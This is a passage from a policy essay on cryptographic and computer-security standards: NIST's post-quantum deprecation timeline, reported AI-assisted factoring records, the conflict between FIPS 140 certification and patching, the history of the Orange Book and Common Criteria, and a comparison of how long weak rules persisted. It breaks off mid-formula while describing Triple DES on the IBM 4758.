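In November 2024 NIST proposed to disallow RSA and elliptic curves after 2035, and to deprecate their weaker key sizes after 2030. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein replied on NIST's mailing list that he had hoped for a "much faster timeline" for elliptic curves (Bernstein and Mattsson, 2024, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*). NIST's final report, published on 27 October 2026, deprecates every approved key size after 2030 but keeps the 2035 cutoff (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). Federal agencies have earlier milestones, 2030 for agreeing on keys and 2031 for signatures (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*).

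Two months before that report, a series of factoring records had put RSA in the news. The previous record, a 250-digit number factored in February 2020, had taken roughly 2,700 core-years of computing. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) reports that Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude's help and published the two primes in *RSA-896*. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

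These records do not by themselves justify an earlier date. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, attributes them to faster engineering with a known method. It estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. At 30 GPU-years for RSA-896, a 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. The estimate holds only if nobody finds a better method.

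On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed three days later that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

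NIST also changed course. In a statement on 3 December, less than six weeks after the final report came out, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), it also said that it would soon release a faster deprecation timetable.

The 2035 date is therefore now too late, and NIST has in effect said so. It was already too late for data that must stay secret for many years. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, in an announcement quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026). Someone who records a medical record sent under RSA in 2034 could read it in 2040 if they can break RSA by then. Whether 2030 is also too late depends on what the companies found, which they have not disclosed.

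There are good reasons not to rush the move to post-quantum algorithms. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration costs more and can take down important systems. The NSA's urgency surprised Schneier because the algorithms are relatively new. They have had less testing than RSA, and AI is finding results about them too. In November Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some problems of the kind that underlie two of NIST's three standards. A panel of cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that using the attack against those standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are themselves far from practical. The panel still advised continuing the transition. It encouraged combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems in which engineers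 can quickly replace a scheme.

For now, organisations have to plan without knowing which of their algorithms is weakest. NIST has not named any. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are the problem. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the NSA already recommended larger curves before the discoveries, so its advice does not confirm this. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at any future findings. After Dual EC, outside experts told NIST not to depend on the NSA's judgement, but they could at least examine the algorithm's two points for themselves.

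## FIPS 140 validation and the patching of certified code

A good algorithm may not protect data if a vendor programs it badly, so US federal agencies must encrypt data with a module that has passed tests under FIPS 140. Each certificate covers one exact version of a module, and fixing a flaw creates an uncertified version. Customers may then have to choose between certified code with a known flaw and fixed code without a certificate, sometimes for months or years.

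### What a certificate covers

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security have run the validation programme together since 1995. They have validated more than 5,000 modules, and over 1,000 of the certificates are active, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a web page updated in November 2026. Many suppliers' contracts require them to use validated modules.

The vendor first sets the module boundary, which can enclose a whole device or just a software library. It then pays an accredited laboratory to test what is inside. The laboratory runs the module on inputs whose correct outputs are already known, a method called known-answer testing. It also reviews the source code, the design documents and samples from the module's source of randomness, according to slides by Lawlor (2025), of the testing company Lightship Security. The module must be able to erase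 its keys and test itself. At the upper three of the standard's four levels, hardware must also resist physical tampering or respond to it. Government reviewers check the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

FIPS 140 validation has a narrow scope. The certificate for the Go programming language's cryptographic library is valid until 12 November 2031, but it applies only when a program uses the library in its approved mode, and it gives no assurance about the strength of keys that the program loads from elsewhere. A company that builds a validated module into a larger product may label the product "FIPS 140-3 Inside" but may not call the product validated. NIST warns that validation gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly.

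Each certificate also names the module's version and the operating systems on which the laboratory tested it. This strictness is justified because a small change to the code can badly weaken security. In 2006 a programmer working on Debian, a version of Linux, disabled a few lines of code in the OpenSSL library to silence a warning from a debugging tool. For almost two years, Debian computers generated keys from only about 32,000 possibilities for each type and length of key, although the software still appeared to work.

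### A flaw found the day after certification

Suppose NIST issues a certificate for a module on Monday, and on Tuesday a researcher finds that a malformed message lets an attacker take over the module. The vendor writes a fix within a week. The fixed version must then go through revalidation to be certified, which means a laboratory tests the changes and government reviewers check a new report.

While a fix awaits validation, a federal customer can install it, but NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unprotected. The customer can instead keep the certified version and try to block the attack another way, such as by switching off the vulnerable feature. But FedRAMP (2025), the programme that checks cloud services for federal use, points out in its policy on cryptographic modules that agencies must also patch known flaws. An agency can therefore break a rule whichever version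 it runs.

*The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, by the market research firm ABI Research, estimates that a full FIPS 140-3 certification takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000. OpenSSL 3.5 came out in April 2025, and its module received its certificate about 19 months later (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). Vendors still have to build the module into their own products and test it there. Some programs contain their own copy of the library, so updating the operating system's copy does not fix them.

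In *FIPS validated modules are dated, are they vulnerable?*, a customer of the Linux company Red Hat described a certified version of the system's kernel, its central program, that dated from August 2015 and had received its certificate in September 2016. When the customer wrote the post, that version was more than two years old, and the customer was working through public lists of the flaws found since.

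Vendors also have a financial reason to leave certified code alone. Peter Hesse, a commenter on Ryan Hurst's blog Unmitigated Risk, wrote that leaving a bug in place is cheaper because changing the code means paying for a new validation and waiting a year or more.

### What the public records show

Hurst examined the public records of 415 recent FIPS 140-3 validations. For 324 of them (78%), he found no public update recorded after the initial validation. Most of these modules therefore still have their original certified version.

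The figure does not show how many of the modules are insecure. Some were probably too new to have needed an update, and a vendor may have sent customers a fix without having it validated. Hesse pointed out that NIST's lists do not distinguish a module its maker has never changed from one its maker has patched eleven times. The records are also vague about components. In Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, Hurst gives the example of a device that lists its startup program as "CNN35XX-UBOOT-4.03-03". This identifies a vendor's modified copy of U-Boot, a widely used startup program, but not which later fixes the vendor has added. Hurst discloses that he advises Binarly, a company whose researchers had just found new flaws in U-Boot.

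In December 2013, OpenSSL's project manager, Steve Marquess, announced a bug that broke the Dual EC random number generator in OpenSSL's certified module. The developers could not fix it without invalidating the module's certificate. LWN, a Linux news site, remarked that a broken Dual EC might be the best defence against its back door. The bug did no harm, but the same rule would have applied to a bug in code that everyone used.

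The OpenSSL project's validated module later fell behind its releases. The module worked only with OpenSSL 1.0.2 and earlier, and free support for 1.0.2 ended in December 2019. NIST did not validate the module for OpenSSL 3.0 until August 2022. For more than two and a half years, anyone who needed the project's own validated module had to pay for extended support or run a version that no longer received public fixes. Some companies avoided this by having their own versions of OpenSSL validated.

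### Why Microsoft stopped recommending FIPS mode

Windows has a setting, usually called FIPS mode, that restricts Windows itself to validated cryptography and is advisory for other programs. Microsoft recommended the setting in its standard security advice until 7 April 2014, when it withdrew the recommendation for customers who had no legal duty to comply.

One reason Microsoft stopped recommending FIPS mode was that .NET, the framework on which many Windows programs run, contained validated and unvalidated versions of the same algorithms. The unvalidated versions had been available longer and were usually much faster, according to Blackshaw in *Microsoft no longer recommends "FIPS mode"*, but programs that used them failed in FIPS mode. FIPS mode also interfered with BitLocker, which encrypts a computer's disk. Companies could not store recovery passwords centrally, because NIST had only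 recently approved a way to turn a password into an encryption key, according to *Whether to enable "System Cryptography"* (2014).

These complaints are mostly about speed and compatibility, and they do not show that validated code was less secure. How-To Geek, however, calls a computer in FIPS mode "arguably less secure", because it cannot use newer methods until somebody has validated them. David (2014), a member of a university mailing list, understood Microsoft to be telling customers to "just trust their code". That advice is reasonable when the vendor has a good security team, but a government buyer cannot apply it to every vendor.

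### Self-tests and verified code

Some of what the laboratories check may not help. Protzenko and Spitters (2024), in *Modernizing FIPS for safe languages and verified libraries*, examine requirements that made sense for sealed hardware but now apply to software. One requires a module to check for tampering by hashing its own code when it starts and comparing the result with a stored value. But an attacker who can alter the code can usually alter the stored value too, and modern operating systems already check signatures on the libraries they load. A software architect at a large cloud provider told Protzenko and Spitters that the company had never seen this check fail.

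The module must also run known-answer tests on itself. According to an internal Microsoft analysis that Protzenko and Spitters cite, these tests can add 60 milliseconds each time certain programs start. FIPS 140-3 reduces this delay by letting a module postpone an algorithm's test until a program first uses that algorithm.

More seriously, the requirements discourage better software. The programming language Rust is designed to prevent memory errors, a common source of security flaws, and Rust programs usually have their libraries built into one file. Rust library developers must therefore either hash the entire program or build the library in a way that is unusual for Rust. Reading the code to hash it also requires switching off some of the language's protections. Other libraries come with a mathematical proof that the code matches its specification, and tools generate some of that code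 automatically. Each laboratory largely decides how to review such code, and Protzenko and Spitters think the resulting uncertainty is enough to deter developers.

Both have worked on tools for verified code, so they would benefit from the changes they propose. Some of their evidence comes from private conversations, but their argument about tampering does not depend on it. They call known-answer testing in the laboratory "incredibly useful" and want to keep it, along with testing on many kinds of computer. They would replace the hash check with a signature that the operating system verifies. For verified libraries, reviewers would examine the specification and the proof.

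### What the laboratories catch

Laboratories that test products for FIPS 140 validation find many mistakes. In a NIST survey described in Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002), 80 of 164 modules submitted for validation had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management. About a quarter of algorithm implementations (88 of 332) also had security flaws. Figures from 2011 show security flaws in 61% of modules, according to NIST's *CMVP handout*, and in 8% of algorithm implementations, according to its *CAVP handout*. Vendors corrected these flaws during testing.

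The numbers come from the laboratories and the agency that runs the programme, and the flaws presumably range from guessable keys to minor departures from the standard. But vendors considered these products ready to sell to the government, and without testing, agencies would have bought many of them with those flaws.

The programme also keeps home-made ciphers out of government. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) criticises how people use the certificates but credits the programme with having "killed off a generation of snake-oil crypto". The TEA1 radio cipher, whose key was secretly shortened, would have failed because it was not an approved algorithm. A product that claimed to use AES but ignored most of the key would also fail, because its output would not match the known answers.

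Hardware modules can also prevent both administrators and intruders from copying a key. Hurst cites the theft of a Microsoft signing key by Storm-0558, a group that used it to break into customers' email accounts. Storing a key in a device that does not allow it to be exported makes such a theft much harder.

Testing can also introduce flaws. 808bits describes a certified YubiKey (a small device for logging in) that was weaker than the consumer model. Its FIPS self-tests left predictable data in memory, which the device then used as part of its first random numbers.

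Vendors can reduce the conflict between certification and patching by drawing a small boundary around the certified code. In 2026 Oracle moved the certified cryptography in its Linux kernel into a separate component, so its engineers can now rebuild the rest of the kernel without changing the certified part (Oracle, *FIPS 140-3 Kernel Module Implementation*, 2026). But the laboratory then tests less of the product. The U-Boot flaws were in code that reads and checks software updates. Such code often lies outside the boundary even when the module depends on it.

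### Attempts to speed up revalidation

In 2016 Fabien Deboyser, a certification engineer at the security company Thales, told an industry conference that FIPS 140 had no procedure for handling vulnerabilities, although comparable schemes did. A group of vendors, laboratories and NIST staff spent two years working on a faster route for validating fixes, which NIST adopted in May 2018. *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses Within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (Deboyser, 2018) sets out the terms. The change may only repair a flaw listed in CVE, the public database of known vulnerabilities. The laboratory tests the affected requirements, and the vendor does not have to meet guidance issued since the original validation. There is no certification fee, and the certificate's expiry date stays the same.

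This removed some reasons for delay, but a fix still had to pass through a laboratory and a government review. In 2025 FedRAMP wrote that when someone discovers a flaw in a validated module, a validated version with the fix "might not exist yet". NIST's public list of FIPS 140-3 modules in process covers only full submissions and larger updates, so outsiders cannot tell from it how long the faster route takes.

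Algorithm testing is the most automated part of the process. A vendor's software can fetch test inputs from a NIST server and send back the outputs, and the vendor can repeat this for every release. NIST describes the rest of the process as still "heavily manual, out of sync" with industry, and is developing tools to automate more of it. The status report on this automation project (NIST, 2026) covers work up to September 2024 but was not published until March 2026.

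Staffing is another constraint. In autumn 2025 Lawlor estimated that about 15 people were reviewing 236 modules, and counted seven validations in August and September. Temporary certificates, introduced in 2024 to clear the backlog, had not shortened the wait much. The programme told laboratories that it would review some simple modules less fully and clear the queue by mid-2026. The *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) from sec-certs, a project that archives certification records, lists 201 modules in process on 8 September, with some still waiting for a reviewer. The queue therefore remained, although vendors had also been submitting new modules all year.

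### The end of FIPS 140-2

The move to FIPS 140-3 added to the work. The new standard follows an international one from 2012, and certificates still apply to exact versions. The programme began validating modules under it in September 2020 and stopped accepting new FIPS 140-2 modules within the next two years. By autumn 2025, according to Lawlor, vendors could no longer submit revalidations under FIPS 140-2. A vendor that then found a flaw in a FIPS 140-2 module could not get a fix certified under that standard, even though the module's certificate could stay active for almost another year.

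Every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate moved to NIST's historical list on 21 September 2026, according to Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline*. NIST distinguishes historical certificates from revoked ones, which nobody may use to show compliance. Allison, an engineer at a company that sells Linux support, writes in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that the modules keep working but agencies should not include them in new purchases. Allison expects auditors of defence contractors to give the old certificates less weight.

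FIPS 140-2 modules lost their active status at the deadline, though their code was no less secure than the day before. This applied even to modules that vendors patched every month, while a FIPS 140-3 module with an old, unrepaired flaw could stay active. The deadline did force vendors to have ageing modules retested, which certificates with no end date would not have done. But not all other rules had been updated for the change, and the regulation on electronic prescriptions still named FIPS 140-2 that summer.

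### FedRAMP's policy on patched modules

FedRAMP's policy of 16 January 2025 distinguishes a "validated module stream", which contains only certified versions, from an "update stream", which contains the latest fixes whether or not they are certified. If a cloud provider cannot use software that is both certified and free of known flaws, FedRAMP generally prefers the fix. When a newer version fixes a known flaw, the provider must install that version promptly if it can, even if it is unvalidated.

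The policy keeps certification as a later check. Providers that use update streams must keep evidence that new major versions go to the validation programme within six months of release. They must document which modules they use and may not describe a module as "FIPS compliant", which can hide the lack of a certificate. FedRAMP accepts that a certified version with a known flaw may sometimes be the safer choice, such as when the provider has already blocked the attack another way.

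In August 2025, Bouncy Castle, which makes a cryptographic library, began releasing patches for its certified modules and cited FedRAMP's policy as the reason (Bouncy Castle, 2025). It told users they could install the patches and remain compliant as long as the cryptographic functions did not change. FedRAMP goes further and generally prefers an update even when it changes those functions.

FedRAMP's authority covers only cloud services, so NIST's view that unvalidated cryptography gives no protection still applies to an agency that runs its own servers. The Defense Department has made a smaller concession. Its certification rules for contractors let an assessor treat a patched module that has lost its validation as a temporary deficiency.

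New FedRAMP rules, launched in June 2026 and compulsory for existing services from 2027, continue this approach. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) says that providers may, should or must use validated modules or their update streams, depending on the certification class, with "must" applying to Class D. The original validation has to be active, so updates to a module whose FIPS 140-2 certificate is now historical apparently do not qualify.

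In October 2026 FedRAMP added a note that an update stream does not cover new algorithms. The exclusion is sensible, because nobody has tested the new algorithm in the module, but it matters a great deal for post-quantum cryptography. In December, when the NSA was urging organisations to hurry, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records in Hurst's collection covered either of the two main post-quantum algorithms. Six of the eight software certificates that included post-quantum signatures had arrived in November.

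FedRAMP's 2025 policy lets cloud providers add a layer of unvalidated encryption as long as a validated layer already meets the requirement. A provider could therefore add post-quantum encryption to its certified encryption without waiting for validation, but it would have to run both.

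## The Orange Book and government purchasing of secure computers

A FIPS 140 certificate covers only the part of a product that encrypts data. In 1983 the US Defense Department published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for rating the security of whole operating systems. People called it the Orange Book after its cover. Its authors expected government purchasing to create a market for computers that could hold military secrets and still admit users with no clearance. Hardly anyone bought such computers, and in 1987 the government settled for a much lower minimum. In 2014 the scheme's American successor gave up broad evaluations of operating systems because they improved security too little to justify their cost.

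### Users without clearance on a shared machine

In the 1960s defence agencies could protect classified data by running one job at a time on a computer in a locked vault. By 1970 they were buying machines that many people could use at once from remote terminals. The Military Airlift Command, for example, mostly moved unclassified cargo and passengers, but it occasionally had to keep a mission secret. It wanted to handle both kinds of mission on one computer that people without clearance would also use. A Defense Department task force reported in 1970 that nobody could make such a computer secure with the technology of the time (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*).

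Lipner worked on the Air Force's research into this problem, reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later created Microsoft's process for developing secure software. Schaefer, the chief scientist of the centre that evaluated products, reaches a different verdict in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*.

Schaefer recalls that the teams who tested operating systems by trying to break in seemed always to succeed. Vendors patched the flaws, but the patches introduced new ones, and the next team usually got in within a couple of weeks. In 1972 an expert panel advising the Air Force proposed having one part of the system do all the security checks. This part would check every attempt to access data, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse completely.

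At first the Defense Department paid contractors to build secure computers. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria that computer companies could meet with their commercial products. It set up an evaluation centre at the NSA in 1981 and published the Orange Book in August 1983.

### Labels and the rule against writing down

The higher classes of the Orange Book required a label on every file and every running program. A label has a level (such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and may have categories, such as the name of a project. A program's label cannot exceed the clearance of the user running it. The operating system compares labels whenever a program tries to use a file, and ordinary users cannot override the result. This is called mandatory access control. Under the more familiar discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who may use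 it.

The standard, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Rainbow Books*, has two rules for comparing labels. If L is the level and K is the set of categories:

- A program may read a file if L(program) ≥ L(file) and K(program) includes everything in K(file).
- A program may write to a file if L(program) ≤ L(file) and K(file) includes everything in K(program).

Suppose a military planner is working at Secret level with the category Convoy:

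| File | Label | Can the planner read it? | Can the planner write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | Unclassified | Yes | No |
| Convoy route | Secret, Convoy | Yes | Yes |
| Submarine positions | Secret, Submarine | No | No |
| War plan | Top Secret, Convoy | No | Yes |

Even if the planner is trustworthy, an enemy could hide instructions in the planner's text editor to copy the convoy route into the weather report, where anyone can read it. Discretionary controls would not stop this, because the editor runs with the planner's own permissions. The second rule would stop it, because a program running at Secret level cannot write to an Unclassified file.

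The same rule makes email awkward. Suppose a depot clerk without clearance asks the planner which day the trucks will need fuel. The answer, "Thursday", is not secret, but the planner cannot send it from a Secret session because that would write to an Unclassified mailbox. The planner cannot even mark the clerk's message as read in that session, because doing so changes an Unclassified file. The planner could reply from an Unclassified session, but could not open the convoy route there to check the day. A message to a colleague at Top Secret would get through, but the colleague's computer could not confirm that it had arrived.

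The rules also leave a gap, because a program can leak data without writing to a file. For example, it might fill and empty the disk in a pattern that another program can observe. The Orange Book called this a covert channel and considered channels slower than one bit a second acceptable in most settings. At one bit a second, a program could leak a 56-bit DES key in about a minute.

### Seven classes

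The standard had seven classes, each including the requirements of the one below. The table gives the examples from the first public draft (May 1982) and the total number of evaluations Lipner lists for 1984 to 1998.

| Class | Main requirements | Example in the 1982 draft | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed | None | None listed |
| C1 | Users log in and can protect their files from each other | Unix | 1 |
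| C2 | A log of each person's actions; finer control over access | RACF and similar add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | GCOS with added security | 28 |
| B2 | Labels on everything; a search for covert channels; a structured design | Multics | 6 |
| B3 | Security checks in a small core that people can analyse | A planned redesign of Multics | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design satisfies the security rules | SCOMP and three others | 4 |

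Some of the authors' colleagues had wanted vendors to choose from separate lists of features and tests, so that each product would suit its intended use. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, argued that purchasing officers were experts in buying, not in comparing security designs, and needed a simple scale. Schell's side won, so an officer could look up the class a project needed and choose from a list of products that had reached it. *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (DoD Computer Security Center, 1985) explains the companion guidance, which set the minimum class for each kind of environment.

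The Orange Book expected vendors to get their existing products rated C2, then add labels to reach B1. The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels" for mandatory access control. They assumed customers would like it and vendors would go on to build B2 to A1 systems, which the staff considered the real work. The plan depended on sales outside the military, but the standard acknowledged that such systems were "viewed by many as only satisfying National Security needs".

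### RACF and the growth of interpretations

In 1984, IBM's RACF was rated C1, although the draft had named it as an example of C2. No other product ever received a C1 rating. Lipner remembers that RACF missed C2 because the system had to ensure that a new file contained nothing from deleted ones, and IBM's engineers thought this would slow the computer too much. Schaefer, who presented IBM with the certificate, writes that RACF failed because customers could switch off its log to improve performance. Both may be right, and in either case IBM had put speed ahead of a C2 feature.

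Later disputes were about what the text meant. C2 required control over access to "named objects", such as files and programs. Evaluators and vendors argued over whether this included the channels that programs use to send each other messages. The standard's writers had worked together for years and thought such terms were clear, but they often disagreed with one another when evaluators asked what the terms meant.

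The evaluators, many of them recent graduates, therefore recorded their decisions and treated them like case law. Agreement could take weeks or years, and the resulting interpretation usually added a requirement. Schaefer calls this "criteria creep". In 1988 a contributor to the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

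The Orange Book required only brief design documents for the C2 and B1 ratings. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted much more, because they could not otherwise understand the products well enough to judge them. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own programmers did not use. Some evaluations took so long that the hardware became obsolete and the vendor abandoned the product.

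The centre's staff knew of flaws in the standard, and Schaefer found it painful to defend "criteria we knew to be flawed". The centre could have revised the text, but its managers wanted the military services and agencies to accept it as a Defense Department standard and feared that changes would reopen the negotiations. After August 1983 they made no changes based on the centre's own experience. In December 1985 the Department of Defense adopted the standard and made it mandatory for its own technical security evaluations (Department of Defense, 1985).

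### "C2 by '92"

Evaluators had completed only ten evaluations by the end of 1987. That July, NTISSC, a government committee on information security, had issued its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987). The policy, summed up in the slogan "C2 by '92", gave federal agencies and their contractors five years to provide C2 protection on any shared computer whose users were not all allowed to see all of its classified or sensitive data.

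The policy listed four main features: a separate login for each person, a log of security events, control over who can use which data, and removal of leftover data. It did not require labels. An agency could make an exception if compliance would cost too much or disrupt its work, but it had to give its reasons in writing and propose alternatives.

The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISs)* (1988) repeated the 1992 deadline and told military buyers to state in their purchasing specifications which class they needed. It exempted personal computers that were technically unable to enforce the required controls, as long as the military did not use them as shared machines.

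By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had been rated B2 or above. The policy increased the number of evaluations from six in 1992 to 17 in 1994, but most of the increase came after its deadline. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so an agency would have struggled to buy a commercial system that had not gone through a C2 evaluation.

A rating did not always describe the computer that people used. Schneier (2001) pointed out in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* that Microsoft's Windows NT received its C2 rating only for a machine with no network connection and no removable disks. Few offices are likely to have used Windows NT that way.

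### Why the higher classes failed

Vendors could not find enough customers for systems rated B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for this reason, and IBM gave its B2 version of the Xenix operating system to a security company instead of continuing to sell it. The Orange Book emphasised keeping data secret, but banks, according to Schaefer, worried far more about someone altering a transaction.

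When the Air Force asked for a B2 system, a purchasing officer refused the request as anticompetitive because only Multics qualified. Without orders, other vendors had little reason to build a competitor. Many buyers specified A1 for computers on which almost every user was cleared for almost everything, although B1 would have been enough. At least one asked for A2, a class that the Orange Book had dropped because nobody could meet it.

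The evaluations also kept the market small. Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) says they could take two or three years, so approved products were always obsolete and remained expensive.

People who did get labelled systems found them hard to use. ADEPT-50, an early military system, gave each new file the highest level of any file opened in the session, and shared it only with people who had access to all of those files. Users could close a file and find that they had locked it. The Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment tested a labelled system on email between people with different clearances, and Lipner describes the result as "almost unusable".

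Designers dealt with such problems by exempting some programs from the rules, since the systems were unusable without exceptions. To let the planner answer the depot clerk, for example, they could allow the mail program to write to Unclassified mailboxes after the planner confirmed that the message contained no secrets. But the mathematical proof behind the higher classes covers only operations that obey the rules. It gives no assurance about an exempt mail program, which could leak a secret through a bug or because the planner clicked the wrong button.

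The main threat also changed. The Orange Book had concentrated on users of one large computer, but by the late 1990s attackers were reaching computers over networks and using bugs in ordinary software. Evaluators were poorly placed to find such bugs. For a C2 product, the standard required at least 20 hours of hands-on testing and five tests of the evaluators' own design.

### The Common Criteria

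European governments had meanwhile developed their own scheme, so a vendor needed two evaluations to sell a product on both sides of the Atlantic. In the late 1990s the United States and its allies replaced their national schemes with the Common Criteria. As under FIPS 140, a vendor pays a laboratory to test a product against a "protection profile", a list of security requirements for that type of product. Anyone can propose a profile. This is close to the flexible approach that Schell had opposed.

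This flexibility let vendors write profiles around what their products already did. They could also look for a lenient laboratory. Anderson reports that evaluations in Germany are very strict and cost perhaps three times as much as those in Hungary.

Evaluations remained slow. *Faulty criteria* (Kash, 2007), by the editor of a government technology magazine, describes federal buyers choosing between an evaluated product that was practically obsolete and a current one that nobody had tested. Buyers of AI models may face the same choice. Anderson adds that the evaluation process could not cope with products that receive monthly security patches.

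There was little evidence that the evaluations helped. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the US scheme for lacking evidence that it improved product security, according to FCW's *GAO* (2006). Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the evaluations were no worse than other inspections but "not cost-effective". The scheme's director replied that her staff were trying to address vendors' complaints.

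Lipner goes further and says that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others, and that this became evident when researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s. Lipner gives no figures, so this is an informed participant's judgement, not a measurement. But the schemes' own members came to agree that examining products and their design documents in detail brought no benefit.

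Some members had begun to question the process by 2005. In March 2014 the US scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would limit them to narrowly specified tests of particular features. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) lists a "significant revision" in August 2015 in its revision history. Evaluations of operating systems therefore continue, but passing one supports a more limited claim about security.

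The Common Criteria still have a role in specialised markets such as smartcards, where industry rules or laws require certification. Britain withdrew in 2019.

### Lipner's verdict and Schaefer's dissent

The best defence of the Orange Book is that most major vendors sought its C2 rating, and C2 features such as separate logins, file permissions and audit logs are now standard in operating systems. Lipner accepts this but leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. Lipner thinks the scheme did more harm than good, because it led researchers and vendors to spend years on mandatory controls, formal models and paperwork that customers did not value.

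Schaefer, one of the standard's original architects, still thinks that seven fixed classes were the right choice and that the Common Criteria are worse. Their many slightly different profiles make products hard to compare, even for expert buyers. Schaefer mainly blames how the centre applied the standard. There were too few experienced evaluators, interpretations took too long, and vendors gave up because they could not predict what an evaluation would cost.

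Schaefer has a point about the evidence, because most of the products the centre evaluated were rated C2 or B1, and their poor record under attack reveals little about B2 and above. Schaefer thinks the design those higher classes required resists many common attacks, but too few people used such systems to show whether it does.

Faster evaluations would have kept more vendors in the scheme but would not have made email any easier for the planner. Schaefer's experience suggests that usability mattered at least as much as delay. The centre's senior staff could not persuade its director or most of its office chiefs to use any product on the approved list, including the centre's own Multics system.

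## What the cases share and where they differ

The six cases differ in how long the rule and the practice lasted after evidence against them appeared. The table below gives dates for each case. A weakness counts as public once outsiders could check the evidence for it, a rule as changed once its makers withdrew or reversed it for at least some users, and a practice as ended once most of the people concerned had stopped.

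| Case | Kind of weakness | Route to binding force | Weakness public | Rule changed | Practice ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password composition and expiry | Little evidence from the start | Guidance that auditors treat as law; regulation of utilities | 2010 | 2017 | Continues |
| Export-grade encryption | Weak on purpose | Export condition | 1995 | 2000 | About 2016 on the web |
| Korean banking software | Aimed at the wrong threat | Regulation | 2011 | 2015 | Continues |
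| US encryption standards: DES | Key became too short, as critics predicted | Mandatory government standard | 1977 | 2005 | 2007 in federal agencies |
| US encryption standards: Dual EC | Probably weak on purpose | Government standard, as one of four options | 2007 | 2013 | After 2015 |
| FIPS 140 certificates | Flaws found after certification | Mandatory standard and purchasing condition | 2013 | 2025, for cloud services | Continues |
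| Orange Book and later evaluations of whole operating systems | Aimed at the wrong threat | Purchasing condition | Late 1990s | 2014 | 2014 |

The lag between the evidence and the rule change was four years in South Korea, five for export-grade encryption, six for Dual EC, seven for passwords, 12 for FIPS 140, about 15 for operating systems and 28 for DES, with a median of seven. Some of these figures depend heavily on the starting point. The DES lag falls to seven years if counted from 1998, when a machine broke DES in under three days, although the median stays the same.

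The cases differ more in what happened after the rule changed. NIST withdrew its approval of DES and gave federal agencies two years to stop using it. Export-grade encryption lasted another 16 years on the web, and the Korean programs have lasted 11 so far. In both cases, the delay after the law changed was about three times as long as the delay before it. The American and Korean governments lifted their requirements without telling anyone to remove the software that met them.

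Rules that were easy to amend did not change sooner. The State Department could have raised the 40-bit limit in a newsletter, and DES came up for regular review. Both still took longer to change than the Korean rule, which required amending a formal regulation.

### What keeps a weak technique in use

Compatibility with older systems kept export ciphers on web servers and DES in banks. It can also undermine a stronger replacement, as Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, show with the IBM 4758, a device that protected banks' encryption keys. Its hardware had the highest FIPS 140 rating and could detect drilling, unusual temperatures and X-rays. To encrypt a message *m*, it used Triple DES with two 56-bit keys, L and R:

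E(L, D(R, E(L, *m*)))

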